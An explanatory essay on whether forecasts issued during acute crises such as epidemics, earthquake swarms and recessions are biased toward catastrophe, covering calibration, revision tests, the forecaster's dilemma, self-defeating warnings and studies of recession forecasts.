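# Are forecasts made during acute crises biased toward catastrophe?

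## What is a crisis forecast, and what would make it biased?

When a bank fails, a war breaks out or a new virus spreads, people publish estimates of how bad it will get. Epidemiologists estimate deaths, economists estimate lost output, and seismologists estimate the odds of a larger earthquake. Governments and firms act on these numbers within days, long before anyone can check them. Many people suspect that these estimates are too high, because alarming news makes disaster seem likely to forecasters.

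A bias toward catastrophe is hard to confirm, because forecasts made during two epidemics, while the toll was still rising, missed in opposite directions. In *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, Chretien, Riley and George (2015) reviewed published models of the 2014 outbreak and found that 18 of the 22 that assumed no new control measures predicted too many cases. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) asked UK experts in April 2020 how many people in the country would die of Covid-19 by the end of the year. The median answer was 30,000, but the official count was 75,346.

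### Which forecasts count

An acute crisis is a sudden, widely noticed event whose eventual severity is still unknown when the forecast is made. One example is the swarm of small earthquakes under the Salton Sea in southern California in August 2020. The US Geological Survey (USGS) counted 54 of them on 10 August (*Salton Sea Earthquake Activity Returns to Normal Levels*, USGS, 2020). By noon on 14 August, a full day had passed without an earthquake of magnitude 2 or more. Under this definition, a forecast made on 10 August counts as a crisis forecast, but one made the following week does not.

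Few crises have definite start and end dates. Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, distinguish "fast-burning" crises, which have a clear beginning and end, from "creeping" ones, which build slowly and may never fully end. They put Covid-19 in the creeping group. That seems right for the pandemic as a whole, though a British forecaster in April 2020 still faced a threat that most of the public had noticed only weeks before and whose toll was very uncertain. Creeping crises are hard to date, so whether a forecast came in the second week or the fourth month depends on which day the analyst picks as the start.

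A crisis forecast is one issued during an acute crisis. A study should select forecasts by that date alone, because selecting them by what happened afterwards ruins the comparison. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of disaster in each of 100 scares, and disaster follows in ten. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but a critic who looks only at the ten disasters will think they were too low, and one who looks only at the other ninety will think they were too high. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) describes how always predicting calamity becomes a good strategy if people examine forecasts only after a catastrophe. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that forecasters face no penalty for exaggerating when the calamity doesn't happen, because nobody then checks.

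### Forecasts and scenarios

A point forecast is a single number, such as the 30,000 deaths above. A probability forecast assigns a probability to each of several outcomes. On 10 August 2020, for example, USGS gave an 80% chance of no earthquake above magnitude 5.4 in the next week, a 19% chance of one between 5.5 and 6.9, and about a 1% chance of one of magnitude 7 or more.

*Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) defines a forecast as an unconditional statement about what to expect. A scenario projection describes what would happen if certain conditions held, usually without estimating how likely those conditions are. People in the field use these terms loosely. The three outcomes in the Salton Sea bulletin are labelled "scenarios", but they have probabilities attached and together cover everything that could happen, so they make up a forecast.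 Marc Baguelin, a modeller at Imperial College London, complained about similar confusion in UK pandemic advice at a workshop reported in *Redefining pandemic preparedness*. He said people use "forecast" for extrapolations of current conditions, for "reasonable worst cases" that assume poor but plausible public compliance, and even for estimates of how many people are ill today.

Confusing scenarios with forecasts matters because scenarios often produce the most frightening numbers. In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 Ebola cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases. These figures assumed no additional interventions and no change in how communities behaved, according to CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2014). By November 2015 the World Health Organization had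 recorded a little over 28,000 cases in the three worst-hit countries. Even the uncorrected figure was almost twenty times too high if read as a forecast, but the scenario's conditions were never met. The same caveat applies to the 18 Ebola models out of 22, since all of them assumed that the response would stay as it was.

If an agency publishes only its worst-case scenario and doesn't say how likely it is, most readers will treat it as a forecast, even if the small print explains that it isn't one. Scenarios should therefore be evaluated too, and one way is to compare them with what happened for as long as their assumptions held. *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty*, an evaluation of a US project that combined Covid-19 projections from many teams, found that the projections lasted an average of 22 weeks before events such as a new variant invalidated their assumptions.

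The other way is to put weights on the scenarios. Runge and colleagues explain that a set of scenarios covering the main uncertainties becomes a proper forecast once each scenario has a probability. Projections for a 2026 outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Ebola strain, show how much the weights can matter. *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections* starts from 2,073 cases in mid-July and gives three planning scenarios for mid-January 2027, with totals of about 2,435, 3,508 and 10,839 cases, but no probabilities. Someone who weighted them 50%, 40% and 10% would expect about 3,700 cases, while someone who weighted them 20%, 30% and 50% would expect about 7,000. Both would be using the same scenarios, so any bias toward catastrophe would have to be in the weights, which crisis publications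 tend to leave out.

### Measuring a miss

Signed error is the forecast minus the outcome, on a scale where higher means worse. The median UK expert predicted 30,000 deaths and the outcome was 75,346, so the signed error was −45,346. A negative error is an undershoot, meaning that the forecast was milder than events, and a positive error is an overshoot. For economic output, a larger fall is higher on the scale, so an economist who predicts a 6% fall before a 4% fall has overshot by two percentage points, even though −6 is less than −4.

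The severity of a crisis also has more than one measure. The experts who underestimated British deaths overestimated the worldwide fatality rate in the same questionnaire. Their median was 10 deaths per 1,000 infections, against a later estimate of 4.55. Crisis forecasts can often look either alarmist or complacent, depending on which question is chosen.

A single probability forecast can't show which way a forecaster leans, because a 10% forecast is compatible with the event happening or not happening. Judging bias takes many forecasts, so that the stated odds can be compared with how often the events happened. Forecasters call a match between the two calibration. Out of 100 disasters that someone rated at 10%, about ten should happen. If only three do, the forecaster leaned toward catastrophe, while 25 would mean the forecaster was too relaxed. Ranges can be checked the same way. Recchia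 and colleagues asked for a range with a 75% chance of containing the true number of deaths, and only 36% of the experts gave one that did.

That last failure is overconfidence, which differs from leaning in one direction because ranges that are too narrow can miss equally on both sides. Recchia and colleagues suggest that forecasters allowed for too few possibilities in both the Ebola and Covid-19 epidemics, though their forecasts missed in opposite directions. A serious alternative to the idea that crises make people gloomy is therefore that crises make outcomes harder to predict and people don't widen their ranges enough to match. Telling the two apart requires looking for systematic error, meaning an average signed error that differs from zero under stated conditions, such as "in the first three months of a crisis".

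### Too severe for the outcome, or too severe for the moment?

People who call a crisis forecast biased may mean that it predicted a worse outcome than the one that occurred, or that the same forecaster, with the same information, would have predicted something milder in calmer circumstances. Only the second meaning implies that the crisis caused the bias. A forecast can also turn out too pessimistic because the forecaster is always gloomy, or because a good forecaster had bad luck.

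A little arithmetic connects the two. Call the forecast made in the crisis C, the forecast the same person would have made in calm with the same information K, and the outcome O. Then

C − O = (C − K) + (K − O)

The left side is the signed error. The first bracket on the right is the effect of timing, and the second is the error the person would have made anyway. Suppose an epidemic kills 100 people, a worried modeller predicts 80, and the same modeller in a calm mood would have predicted 60. The forecast is 20 too low, but 20 higher than it would have been without the worry. So the undershoot of April 2020 doesn't show that alarm had no effect on the experts, because they might have guessed even lower without it. Similarly, the Ebola overshoot could have had causes other than alarm.

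Nobody observes K. A crisis brings alarm and information together, and researchers see only the resulting forecast. The cleanest evidence therefore comes from events that frighten people without giving them new information about the risk. Dessaint and Matray (2017), in *Do managers overreact to salient risks?*, studied firms that a US hurricane had missed but that were near the disaster area. One landfall does not help predict another in the next two years, which they checked against the record. Yet these firms raised their cash holdings by 1.1 percentage points of total assets, or about $15 million on average, compared with firms farther away. Their regulatory filings also became more likely to mention hurricane risk. Both effects faded within about two years. If managers had learned something new about hurricane risk, they would presumably have kept the extra cash.

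This is good evidence that a vivid event can change perceived risk on its own. It is less direct evidence about forecasts, because cash is an indirect measure of what the managers believed and nobody asked them for a probability.

A study of stock analysts gets closer, because analysts publish numbers. *WBS researchers find terrorist attacks affect market forecasts*, a summary from Warwick Business School, covers 91 terrorist attacks and mass shootings in the United States between 1994 and 2016. Analysts within 100 miles of an attack were 8.7% more likely to issue a more pessimistic forecast of company earnings in the next 30 days, even when the attack had no connection with financial markets. The paper behind the summary, *Terrorist Attacks, Analyst Sentiment, and Earnings Forecasts*, compares these forecasts with the consensus, the average of what analysts predict for the same company.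 This comparison can show whether analysts became more pessimistic after an attack, but not whether they became less accurate. If the consensus was too optimistic, the more pessimistic forecasts may have been more accurate.

### When a higher number is the right one

Outside such special cases, the crisis is itself evidence, and forecasters should take it into account. They should start from a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. According to USGS's *What is the probability that an earthquake is a foreshock*, about 5% of earthquakes worldwide are followed within a week by a larger one nearby. A forecaster who knows only that an earthquake has just struck should therefore start from about 5%, and would need a further reason to forecast 40%.

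Whether a crisis forecast looks biased depends heavily on which cases it is compared with. In a typical week, the chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake on the southernmost San Andreas Fault, which ends about eight miles from the Salton Sea earthquake swarm, is roughly 1 in 10,000. On 10 August 2020, with the swarm at its peak, USGS put the chance for the coming week at about 1%. It lowered the estimate to about 1 in 1,000 the next day and to 1 in 10,000 by 14 August. No large earthquake came. The hundredfold increase and quick reversal can look like panic when compared only with a typical week.

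Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what would justify the jump from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. It multiplies the prior odds by how many times more often such evidence appears when the event is coming than when it isn't. The jump requires a multiplier of about 100, so the forecast was sound if swarms like this one are about a hundred times as common in weeks that lead into a great earthquake as in weeks that don't. If the true multiplier were 10, the 1% forecast would have been an overreaction, and if it were 500, an underreaction. The absence of a large earthquake that week doesn't show whether the forecast was sound, because no such earthquake would follow a correct 1% forecast 99 times out of 100.

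Seismologists can test their revised forecasts against a long record of past earthquake sequences. Van der Elst and Hardebeck (2022), in *Prospective and retrospective evaluation of the U.S. Geological Survey public aftershock forecast*, tested the forecasts for the earthquakes that struck southwest Puerto Rico from 2019 to 2021 and found that they performed well overall, including on the chance of at least one earthquake of a given size. So forecasts made during a crisis can put the risk far above normal and still be accurate. It is much less clear whether economists, epidemiologists or war analysts manage the same. They have fewer comparable cases, and disputes over whether one of their forecasts is alarmist are often about how much the crisis multiplies the normal risk, which neither side can look up.

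### What the evidence could show

Four answers are possible, and they would call for different corrections.

Forecasts made during a crisis may be too severe on average, as many people suspect, in which case readers should expect milder outcomes than those forecast. They may instead be too mild, in which case expecting milder outcomes would increase the error, and the forecasts that sounded hysterical in the first weeks deserved more attention than they got.

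Forecasts may also be too mild early in a crisis and too severe later. Imagine a crisis that ends with 50,000 deaths, in which forecasters predict 20,000 in the second week and 90,000 in the third month. A study that pools both dates would find an average overestimate of only 5,000 and report little bias, even though every forecast was badly wrong. The date of each forecast therefore matters as much as its size, and two careful studies of the same crisis can reach opposite conclusions if one samples early forecasts and the other samples late ones.

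A forecast's error may not be measurable. Some of the most feared events, such as a nuclear exchange, have produced too few outcomes to check any stated probability against. Some published numbers describe what would happen under conditions that were then not met. Other warnings prompt the action that stops them from coming true. If the Ebola figures of September 2014 helped bring in the response that ended the epidemic, then the gap between them and the final count is partly a result of the warning's success.

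## How can a bias toward catastrophe be measured?

Testing whether crisis forecasts are biased toward catastrophe requires a large set of them, selected by date, and something to compare them with. Researchers can compare them with outcomes, either by averaging the signed errors of point forecasts or by checking the calibration of probabilities. They can also compare each forecast with later forecasts by the same person, as in the revision test. All three methods have too little data when the feared event is rare.

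### Averaging the errors

The researcher first needs a rule for dating the start of a crisis, such as the day a government declares an emergency. They then collect every forecast published in the next 30 days and average the signed errors across many crises. An average well above zero means that forecasts made in the first month systematically overshot. Repeating this for the second and third months shows whether the error changes sign as the crisis goes on.

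Crises differ so much in size that one pandemic could outweigh twenty small outbreaks in a raw average of forecast errors. Percentage errors adjust for size but bias the average toward overshoot. A forecast of 10,000 deaths when 1,000 people die is 900% too high, while a forecast of 1,000 when 10,000 die is only 90% too low. The average of the two is an overshoot of 405%, even though both forecasts were off by a factor of ten. If each error is instead measured as the logarithm of forecast divided by outcome, the two cancel.

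The right test also depends on whether the forecaster meant to give a mean or a median. Suppose an outbreak has five equally likely death tolls: 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 50,000. The median is 1,000, but the mean is 11,320 because of the one very bad possibility. A forecaster who knows these odds perfectly and publishes the median will be too low by 10,320 on average. Average signed error is therefore a fair test only of forecasts of the mean. For medians, the researcher should check whether outcomes fall above the forecast about as often as below it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* makes the same point about scoring, where squared error suits forecasts of a mean and absolute error suits forecasts of a median. People who publish numbers in a crisis rarely explain which they mean, and since epidemics and wars have a few very bad possibilities, some forecasts that look too low may be accurate medians.

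Fifty economists who forecast the same recession see the same data and tend to make similar errors, so their forecasts count for little more than one observation. The effective sample size is therefore the number of crises. If forecasts typically miss by 50% in either direction, it would take about 25 separate crises to distinguish an average overshoot of 20% from chance.

### Checking the stated odds

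Researchers can test probability forecasts for bias by checking their calibration, but they must group the crises by stated probability, not by outcome. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* gives the example of a supermarket that predicts sales of thousands of items. Some items don't sell each day, and the forecasts for those items were all too high, because nobody forecasts negative sales. Looking only at crises that didn't end in catastrophe makes forecasters look alarmist for the same reason.

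It takes many crises to establish whether a forecaster is well calibrated. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance of disaster to each of 25 crises, the expected number of disasters is five, but the actual number will be between two and nine about 95% of the time. A record of 25 crises therefore can't distinguish a forecaster who is right from one who should have said 10% or 30%.

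Calibration also fails to detect forecasters who rely too heavily on the latest news, a mistake that seems likely in a crisis. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019), by the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, describes a person who forgets all earlier evidence and reports only what the latest signal implies. Suppose each day's news points toward the true outcome three times in four, and this person gives 75% to whichever outcome that day's news favors. They will be right 75% of the time, so they are perfectly calibrated. But they may give a 75% chance of war on Monday and 25% on Tuesday, and after a month of news they will be no surer than on the first day.

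### The revision test

A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of disaster today but expects to say 10% next month should say 10% now. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might give later, weighted by how likely each is. Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale. If forecasters use their information well, their revisions will average zero across crises.

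Suppose a forecaster initially puts the risk of disaster at 5%. Early news has a 1 in 4 chance of raising the risk to 20%, and otherwise it rules the disaster out. The starting figure was correct, since a quarter of 20% is 5%. Once the risk reaches 20%, the disaster happens one time in five, and the forecast falls to zero the other four times.

Even a forecaster who made no mistake will therefore usually lower the forecast after the scare. Over 100 such scares, 80 forecasts fall by 20 points and 20 rise by 80 points. The falls and the rises each total 1,600 points, so the average revision is zero.

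Suppose an alarmist says 40% at the same point, when the true risk is still 20%. This person's forecasts also fall in 80 scares out of 100, so counting the falls would not distinguish the two forecasters. But each fall is now 40 points and each rise only 60, for totals of −3,200 and +1,200 points. The average revision is −20 points, exactly the amount by which the alarmist overshot. A complacent forecaster who says 10% would have an average revision of +10 points.

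This test doesn't require waiting for the outcome. Researchers can use a forecast made three months later instead, provided that forecast is unbiased. If forecasters are still too gloomy after three months, the revisions will understate their initial bias.

A poorly chosen starting point can invalidate the test. A researcher who starts each series at its highest forecast will find a decline nearly every time, because no later forecast can be higher. In the example above, the only forecasts that peaked at 20% are those that later fell to zero, since the others rose to 100%. The starting point has to be something an observer could have identified at the time, such as the day the bank failed.

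Random error can similarly be mistaken for overreaction. Researchers who study language models use a version of the test that relates each revision to the probability held before it. *Martingale Score* (2025), for example, applies it to models' answers to questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket. If high probabilities tend to fall and low ones tend to rise, the forecasts normally reflect overreaction. But *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) points out that a perfectly rational agent would produce the same pattern if its stated probabilities contained some random error, because a number that is high partly by accident will tend to be lower next time. A study of crises that picked out the most alarming forecasts and followed them would have the same problem. When the researcher picks forecasts by date, accidental highs and lows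 cancel.

The probability of a war before 31 December should fall a little on every quiet day, because less time is left. Augenblick and Rabin give a similar example, a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. An observer's confidence in him rises slightly each day and collapses if the gaffe comes. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a single series of small movements, however long, can never show that a forecaster is irrational. So if someone gives a 10% chance of war in the first week of a crisis and then gradually lowers it to zero over six months, that series alone is no evidence that the first forecast was too high. Testing for that bias requires averaging over many crises, including those in which war came.

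### How much should a forecast move?

Augenblick and Rabin's main result is about the size of revisions, whatever their direction. They measure a forecaster's uncertainty about an event as p(1 − p), where p is the stated probability. Uncertainty is greatest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and zero when the forecaster is sure. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. If the outcome eventually becomes known, uncertainty falls to zero, so total expected movement equals p(1 − p) at the starting probability.

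When a forecast goes from p to q, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − q). For a rational forecaster, q equals p on average, so this difference averages zero.

The example with the 5% risk has three possible histories.

| History | Chance | Forecasts | Squared movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scare | 75% | 5%, 0 | 0.0025 |
| Scare, no disaster | 20% | 5%, 20%, 0 | 0.0625 |
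| Scare, then disaster | 5% | 5%, 20%, 100% | 0.6625 |

The average of the last column, weighted by the chances, is 0.0475, which equals 0.05 × 0.95. If the forecaster jumps to 40% in the scare when the true risk is 20%, expected movement rises to 0.0825, which is 74% higher than it should be.

This test's ability to detect alarmism depends on including the jump into the crisis. If the data begin with the scare, the alarmist's uncertainty at 40% is 0.24 but the expected movement from there is only 0.20, so the alarmist seems to move too little. Under the formula, forecasts that drift toward 50% move too much and those that drift away from it move too little, and the alarmist's forecast drifts away as it sinks from 40% toward the true risk of 20%. Most crisis probabilities are below 50%, so average drift is a better measure of whether they are too severe.

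Augenblick and Rabin make the same point about their own movement test, which they designed to detect other errors. They simulated a forecaster who updated correctly but started at 60% when 50% was right. With 100 question histories, a simple test for average drift detected the error 52% of the time. The movement test detected it 6% of the time, barely above its 5% false-alarm rate. For a forecaster who gave each piece of news too much weight, the movement test detected the error 62% of the time and the drift test 3%. The drift test failed there because the news was as likely to push the forecaster up as down, so the errors cancelled out. Early in a crisis, most news is bad, so overreaction should show up as drift too.

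The movement test can sometimes give strong evidence from a single question that a forecaster is irrational. For a series that starts at 10% and ends when the truth is known, a rational forecaster's total movement will exceed 1.64 at most 5% of the time. Seven swings between 10% and 60% would exceed that threshold, since each adds 0.5², or 0.25.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 593,218 probability estimates by 3,408 volunteers on 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement was 20% greater than the reduction in uncertainty. People who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second half, so jumpiness seems to be a stable habit. Noise could explain the whole gap only if the typical error on a forecast of 50% were 13 points, which is implausibly large. These forecasters evidently overreacted to something, but the result covers all their questions,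 both calm and alarming, and doesn't show whether they overreacted toward disaster.

Prices in betting and financial markets can also serve as forecasts, and their errors depend on how far away the outcome is. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, studied sports bets on more than 20,000 events and options on the S&P 500 share index with 955 expiry dates. Prices moved too much long before the outcome, when a day's news carries little information, and too little close to it, when news carries a lot. In the options data, the switch came about two weeks before expiry. Prices moved too much on average over the whole life of an option, so the average alone would not have revealed the underreaction at the end. Option prices also reflect traders' dislike of risk as well as their beliefs, which makes them weaker evidence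 about forecasting than a series of stated probabilities would be. But the same pattern appeared in a laboratory experiment, where the researchers knew exactly how informative each signal was.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Most public judgments of forecasters use none of these tests. Instead, forecasters become famous for having predicted a disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma*, by Sebastian Lerch and three co-authors, lists headlines about them, including "Dr. Doom" and "He told us so" after the financial crisis of 2007–08. The paper also includes a simulation of the effects of judging forecasters this way.

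They drew 10,000 outcomes from a bell curve centered on zero and treated high numbers as extreme events. Each outcome was the sum of a predictable part, which accounted for a third of the variance, and an unpredictable part. The "perfect" forecaster always forecast the predictable part. The "unconditional" forecaster always forecast zero. The "extremist" knew as much as the perfect forecaster but added 2.5 to every forecast, a large exaggeration given that only 5% of outcomes exceed 1.64.

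| Forecaster | Mean absolute error, all outcomes | Mean absolute error, top 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

Over all outcomes, the extremist is about four times as far off as the perfect forecaster, but on the top 5% the extremist is closer. This happens because extreme outcomes are mostly bad luck, which nobody could have predicted. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecaster will have forecast 0.67 on average, because only a third of an extreme outcome was foreseeable. The extremist will have forecast 3.17, which is slightly closer. When most of the variation in the same simulation is predictable, the perfect forecaster is more accurate on the extremes too. The dilemma is therefore worst in fields where forecasting is hard, which surely include wars and financial panics.

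Forecasters who understand this have a reason to exaggerate, and a standard result on scoring rules shows by how much. If a rule that rewards honest probabilities is changed to give disasters more weight than non-disasters, forecasters can expect to score best by multiplying their real probabilities by the weights and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. If disasters count nine times as much, a forecaster who believes the risk is 10% does best by saying 50%. If only disasters count, the best answer is 100%. The rewards in public life are less formal, but *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* mentions television interviews, well-paid contracts and book sales for people who correctly predicted a crash.

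Courts have applied the same selection. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, six scientists and a government official were tried for failing to warn the public. In 2012 a court convicted all seven of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced them to six years in prison. The scientists were later acquitted, but the official's conviction stood, with a reduced sentence of two years. A seismologist who watched that trial would have good reason to issue a warning the next time, even if an earthquake were unlikely.

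A list of famous predictions of doom that failed is as selective as a list of people who correctly predicted disasters, and it makes forecasters as a group look alarmist. Studies that sort years into recessions and expansions before comparing the forecasts have the same defect, because they also select by outcome. Selecting forecasts by date, including the unremarkable ones, avoids this bias in both directions.

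For researchers who care mainly about severe outcomes, Lerch and his co-authors recommend scoring rules that assess only the probabilities a forecaster assigned to the severe range, and that are applied every time, whether or not anything severe happened. In their simulation, one such rule gave the perfect forecaster an average penalty of 0.018 and the extremist 0.575.

### When nothing happens

A simpler problem is that the most feared events hardly ever occur. Suppose an analyst gives a 1% chance of catastrophe in each of n independent crises, and no catastrophe comes. If the 1% was right, the chance of seeing none is 0.99 raised to the power n. Rejecting the 1% at the usual 5% significance level requires that chance to fall below 5%, which takes 299 crises. After 100 crises without a catastrophe, the chance is still 37%, so the record would not be surprising if the analyst was right.

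The number of crises that must end without a catastrophe to show that a forecast was too high is roughly three divided by the forecast probability. That is 29 crises for a 10% forecast and almost 3,000 for a forecast of 1 in 1,000. The crises must be separate. If 299 analysts each give a 1% chance of catastrophe in the same standoff, its peaceful end is one observation.

The revision test doesn't avoid this problem. If a rational forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance, the forecast will fall to zero 99 times out of 100, and the one rise of 99 points will balance those falls. In a sample without a catastrophe, the average revision will be negative and a perfect forecaster will look alarmist. Even if the chance is 20%, there is an 11% chance that ten scares in a row will end without a disaster.

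Complacency is much easier to expose than a bias toward catastrophe. If an analyst gives a risk of 1 in 1,000 and the catastrophe happens in the first crisis, either the estimate was too low or something very unlikely happened. One catastrophe can discredit a forecast that was far too low, while it takes hundreds of crises without one to discredit a forecast that was somewhat too high. This holds only if the critic chose the analyst before the outcome was known. If a thousand analysts each gave 1 in 1,000 to a different disaster, about one of the disasters would be expected to happen even if every estimate was right.

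Researchers can make some progress by asking analysts to forecast milder, more common events. There are too few nuclear standoffs to test forecasts of nuclear war directly, but there are many border clashes, and analysts can estimate the chance that each will kill 100 people. Analysts who overestimate that chance may also overestimate the chance of nuclear war. The inference is shaky, since someone could be well calibrated on clashes and poorly calibrated on nuclear war, but it is probably better than having no test.

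### Warnings that change the outcome

All these tests assume that the forecast does not affect the outcome. That assumption fails for a self-defeating forecast, a warning that helps prevent what it predicts. Suppose an epidemic would kill 10,000 people if nobody reacted, a modeler forecasts 10,000 deaths, and the public takes enough care to halve the toll. The signed error is +5,000, all of it caused by the warning. A forecast can also help cause what it predicts. A prediction that a bank will fail may lead depositors to withdraw their money, so that a forecast that would have been too pessimistic turns out to be accurate.

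Forecasters often argue that their warnings prevented the catastrophe they predicted, and this is hard to refute. People who predicted nuclear terrorism after 2001 could make this argument. Its strength depends on what the forecaster claimed. "10,000 deaths if behavior doesn't change" is a scenario projection, which stops applying once behavior changes. An unconditional prediction of 10,000 deaths is a forecast, and it should already allow for how people are likely to react, including to the forecast itself.

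A forecast can in principle account for the precautions it prompts. Suppose 10,000 people would die if nobody took precautions, and every 1,000 deaths in the forecast lead people to take precautions that save 500 lives. A forecast of 10,000 deaths would then result in 5,000, and a forecast of 5,000 would result in 7,500, but a forecast of 6,667 would be correct. In practice nobody knows how strongly the public will respond, and a modeler who cares about saving lives may prefer a forecast that is too high.

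Researchers can partly avoid the problem by choosing forecasts that couldn't have affected the outcome. Nobody can prevent an aftershock, which is one reason seismology is a good field for testing crisis forecasts. Private forecasts that officials never saw are also useful, as are forecasts about distant countries by people with no influence there. If such forecasts overshoot as much as public warnings do, prevention probably doesn't explain the overshoot.

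### Surveys that a crisis interrupts

None of the tests so far shows whether the crisis itself changed anyone's forecast. Sometimes an event happens during a survey, so some people answer before it and others after. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the difference between their answers is the effect of the event.

*Political Shocks and Inflation Expectations* (Dräger, Gründler and Potrafke, 2022) uses a survey of economics professors at German universities that happened to be under way when Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The survey had opened two days earlier, and about two thirds of the 145 participants answered before the invasion. Those who answered afterwards expected inflation in 2022 to be 0.75 percentage points higher than those who answered before. The latest monthly figure at the time was 4.9%. The difference was 0.47 points for 2023, and there was no significant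 effect for 2026. The 2022 result is solid, but the 2023 result is less certain because it only just passed a loose test of significance and disappeared when the analysis allowed for differences between individual days after the invasion.

Many of the professors who answered after the invasion mentioned the war as a cause of inflation, often along with energy prices or supply shortages, so they had reasons for their higher forecasts. The survey therefore measured the combined effect of new information and any alarm, and it can't separate the two. It also doesn't show whether the higher forecasts were too high. To find out, the researcher has to compare both groups' forecasts with the inflation that followed. The crisis made forecasts worse if the people who answered before the event were closer, and better if those who answered afterwards were closer, even if they still missed.

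The design depends on two assumptions, which Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández set out in *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*. The first is that nothing else changed the answers at about the same time. Governments respond to a shock within days, and their responses may affect the answers more than the shock does. The German study checked for this by dropping everyone who answered after Germany announced sanctions on 27 February, and the result hardly changed. The second assumption is that when people answered had nothing to do with their opinions. That often fails in face-to-face surveys, where interviewers finish one region before moving to the next. Among the professors, the early and late groups were similar in age, sex, field and location, but the late group had only about 50 people, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

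A different error arises when people half expected the event. President Biden had said on 18 February that he was convinced Russia would invade. Any professor who believed him would have raised their forecast before the survey opened, so the measured effect would be too small.

Single studies of this type deserve some suspicion. *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs* reports more than 45 million placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none, on survey data from 40 countries between 2002 and 2024. The standard methods produced false positives at more than twice the intended 5% rate. Muñoz and colleagues suggest studying several events of the same kind so that their individual peculiarities average out.

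The reaction a survey measures also depends on when it closes. In a later version of their study, Dräger and colleagues (2023) compared the professors with a representative sample of German households. The households raised their forecasts for 2022 by only 0.35 points, some days after the invasion. A survey that closed on 25 February would have recorded the professors' reaction and missed most of the households'.

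## Do economists overstate recessions once they are under way?

Economists mostly do not overstate recessions once they are under way. In the first months of a recession, economists as a group expect too little damage, and in deep recessions they are still too optimistic a year later. But they tend to underestimate the recovery, though that finding depends partly on how researchers sort the years.

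Recessions suit the tests described above because economists forecast growth constantly and official statistics later record the outcome. Consensus Economics, a survey firm, asks panels of forecasters every month about growth in the current and next calendar years. This produces up to 24 consensus forecasts of each country's growth in a given year. A forecast that overestimates growth counts as an undershoot.

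### The year before and the year itself

An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, compared consensus forecasts with actual growth in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They counted any year in which output fell as a recession, giving 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years, or 12%. In April of the year before each recession, the consensus forecast was for a fall in output in only five of the 153 cases.

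| Date of forecast | Recessions missed, out of 153 | Average overestimate of growth in recession years (points) | False alarms, out of 1,153 other years |
|---|---|---|---|
| April, year before | 148 | 5.9 | 8 |
| October, year before | 139 | 4.8 | 18 |
| April, recession year | 69 | 2.0 | 27 |
| October, recession year | 35 | 0.4 | 33 |

Between October and the following April, forecasters cut their forecasts in 147 of the 153 cases, but the cuts were too small. In January 2008, for example, the panel for the United States expected growth of about 3% in 2009, but output fell by about 3%. Forecasts from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had almost the same errors as those from the private panels.

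The table also counts all the recessions economists predicted, whether or not they happened. In April of the year being forecast, the consensus predicted 111 falls in output, of which 84 happened. There were 153 recessions in total, and by October the consensus predicted 151. If economists habitually exaggerated bad news, they would have predicted more recessions than occurred, but they didn't at any of the four dates. This is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because a forecaster who sees a 30% chance of a recession will normally still forecast growth.

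The false alarms were mostly small. In the 27 years that forecasters wrongly classed as recessions in April, growth was on average 2.6 points higher than forecast. By October the gap was 1.5 points, and in many of these cases the forecast was just below zero and actual growth was just above it.

When An and colleagues dropped the recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis, the pattern barely changed, which suggests that forecasters missed sudden crises and slower slumps in much the same way. They also looked at 175 booms, meaning years when growth was well above a country's average. Forecasters missed those too, and even in December of a boom year the consensus was about 1.5 points too low. So forecasters seem to be slow to predict anything unusual, good or bad.

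### Month by month from the start

Dovern and Jannsen (2015), in *Systematic Errors in Growth Expectations over the Business Cycle*, dated recessions by quarter instead of by calendar year so that they could tell how many months into a recession each forecast was made. They compared 10,677 consensus forecasts for 19 advanced economies from 1990 to 2013 with the first official growth figures, because those are the numbers forecasters are usually trying to predict.

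Around the start of a severe recession, defined as one in which output fell over a whole calendar year and not only in some quarters, the consensus forecast overestimated growth by 3 to 4 percentage points. The error began to shrink about three months in, and the largest corrections came between the sixth and twelfth months. A year after the start, forecasters were still overestimating growth by more than 1 point.

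In mild recessions, forecasters initially overestimated growth by about 1 point. The error began to shrink after about four months and was gone by about the ninth, so on average they didn't exaggerate mild recessions either. In long recessions, forecasts for the second or third consecutive year were about as over-optimistic as forecasts for the first.

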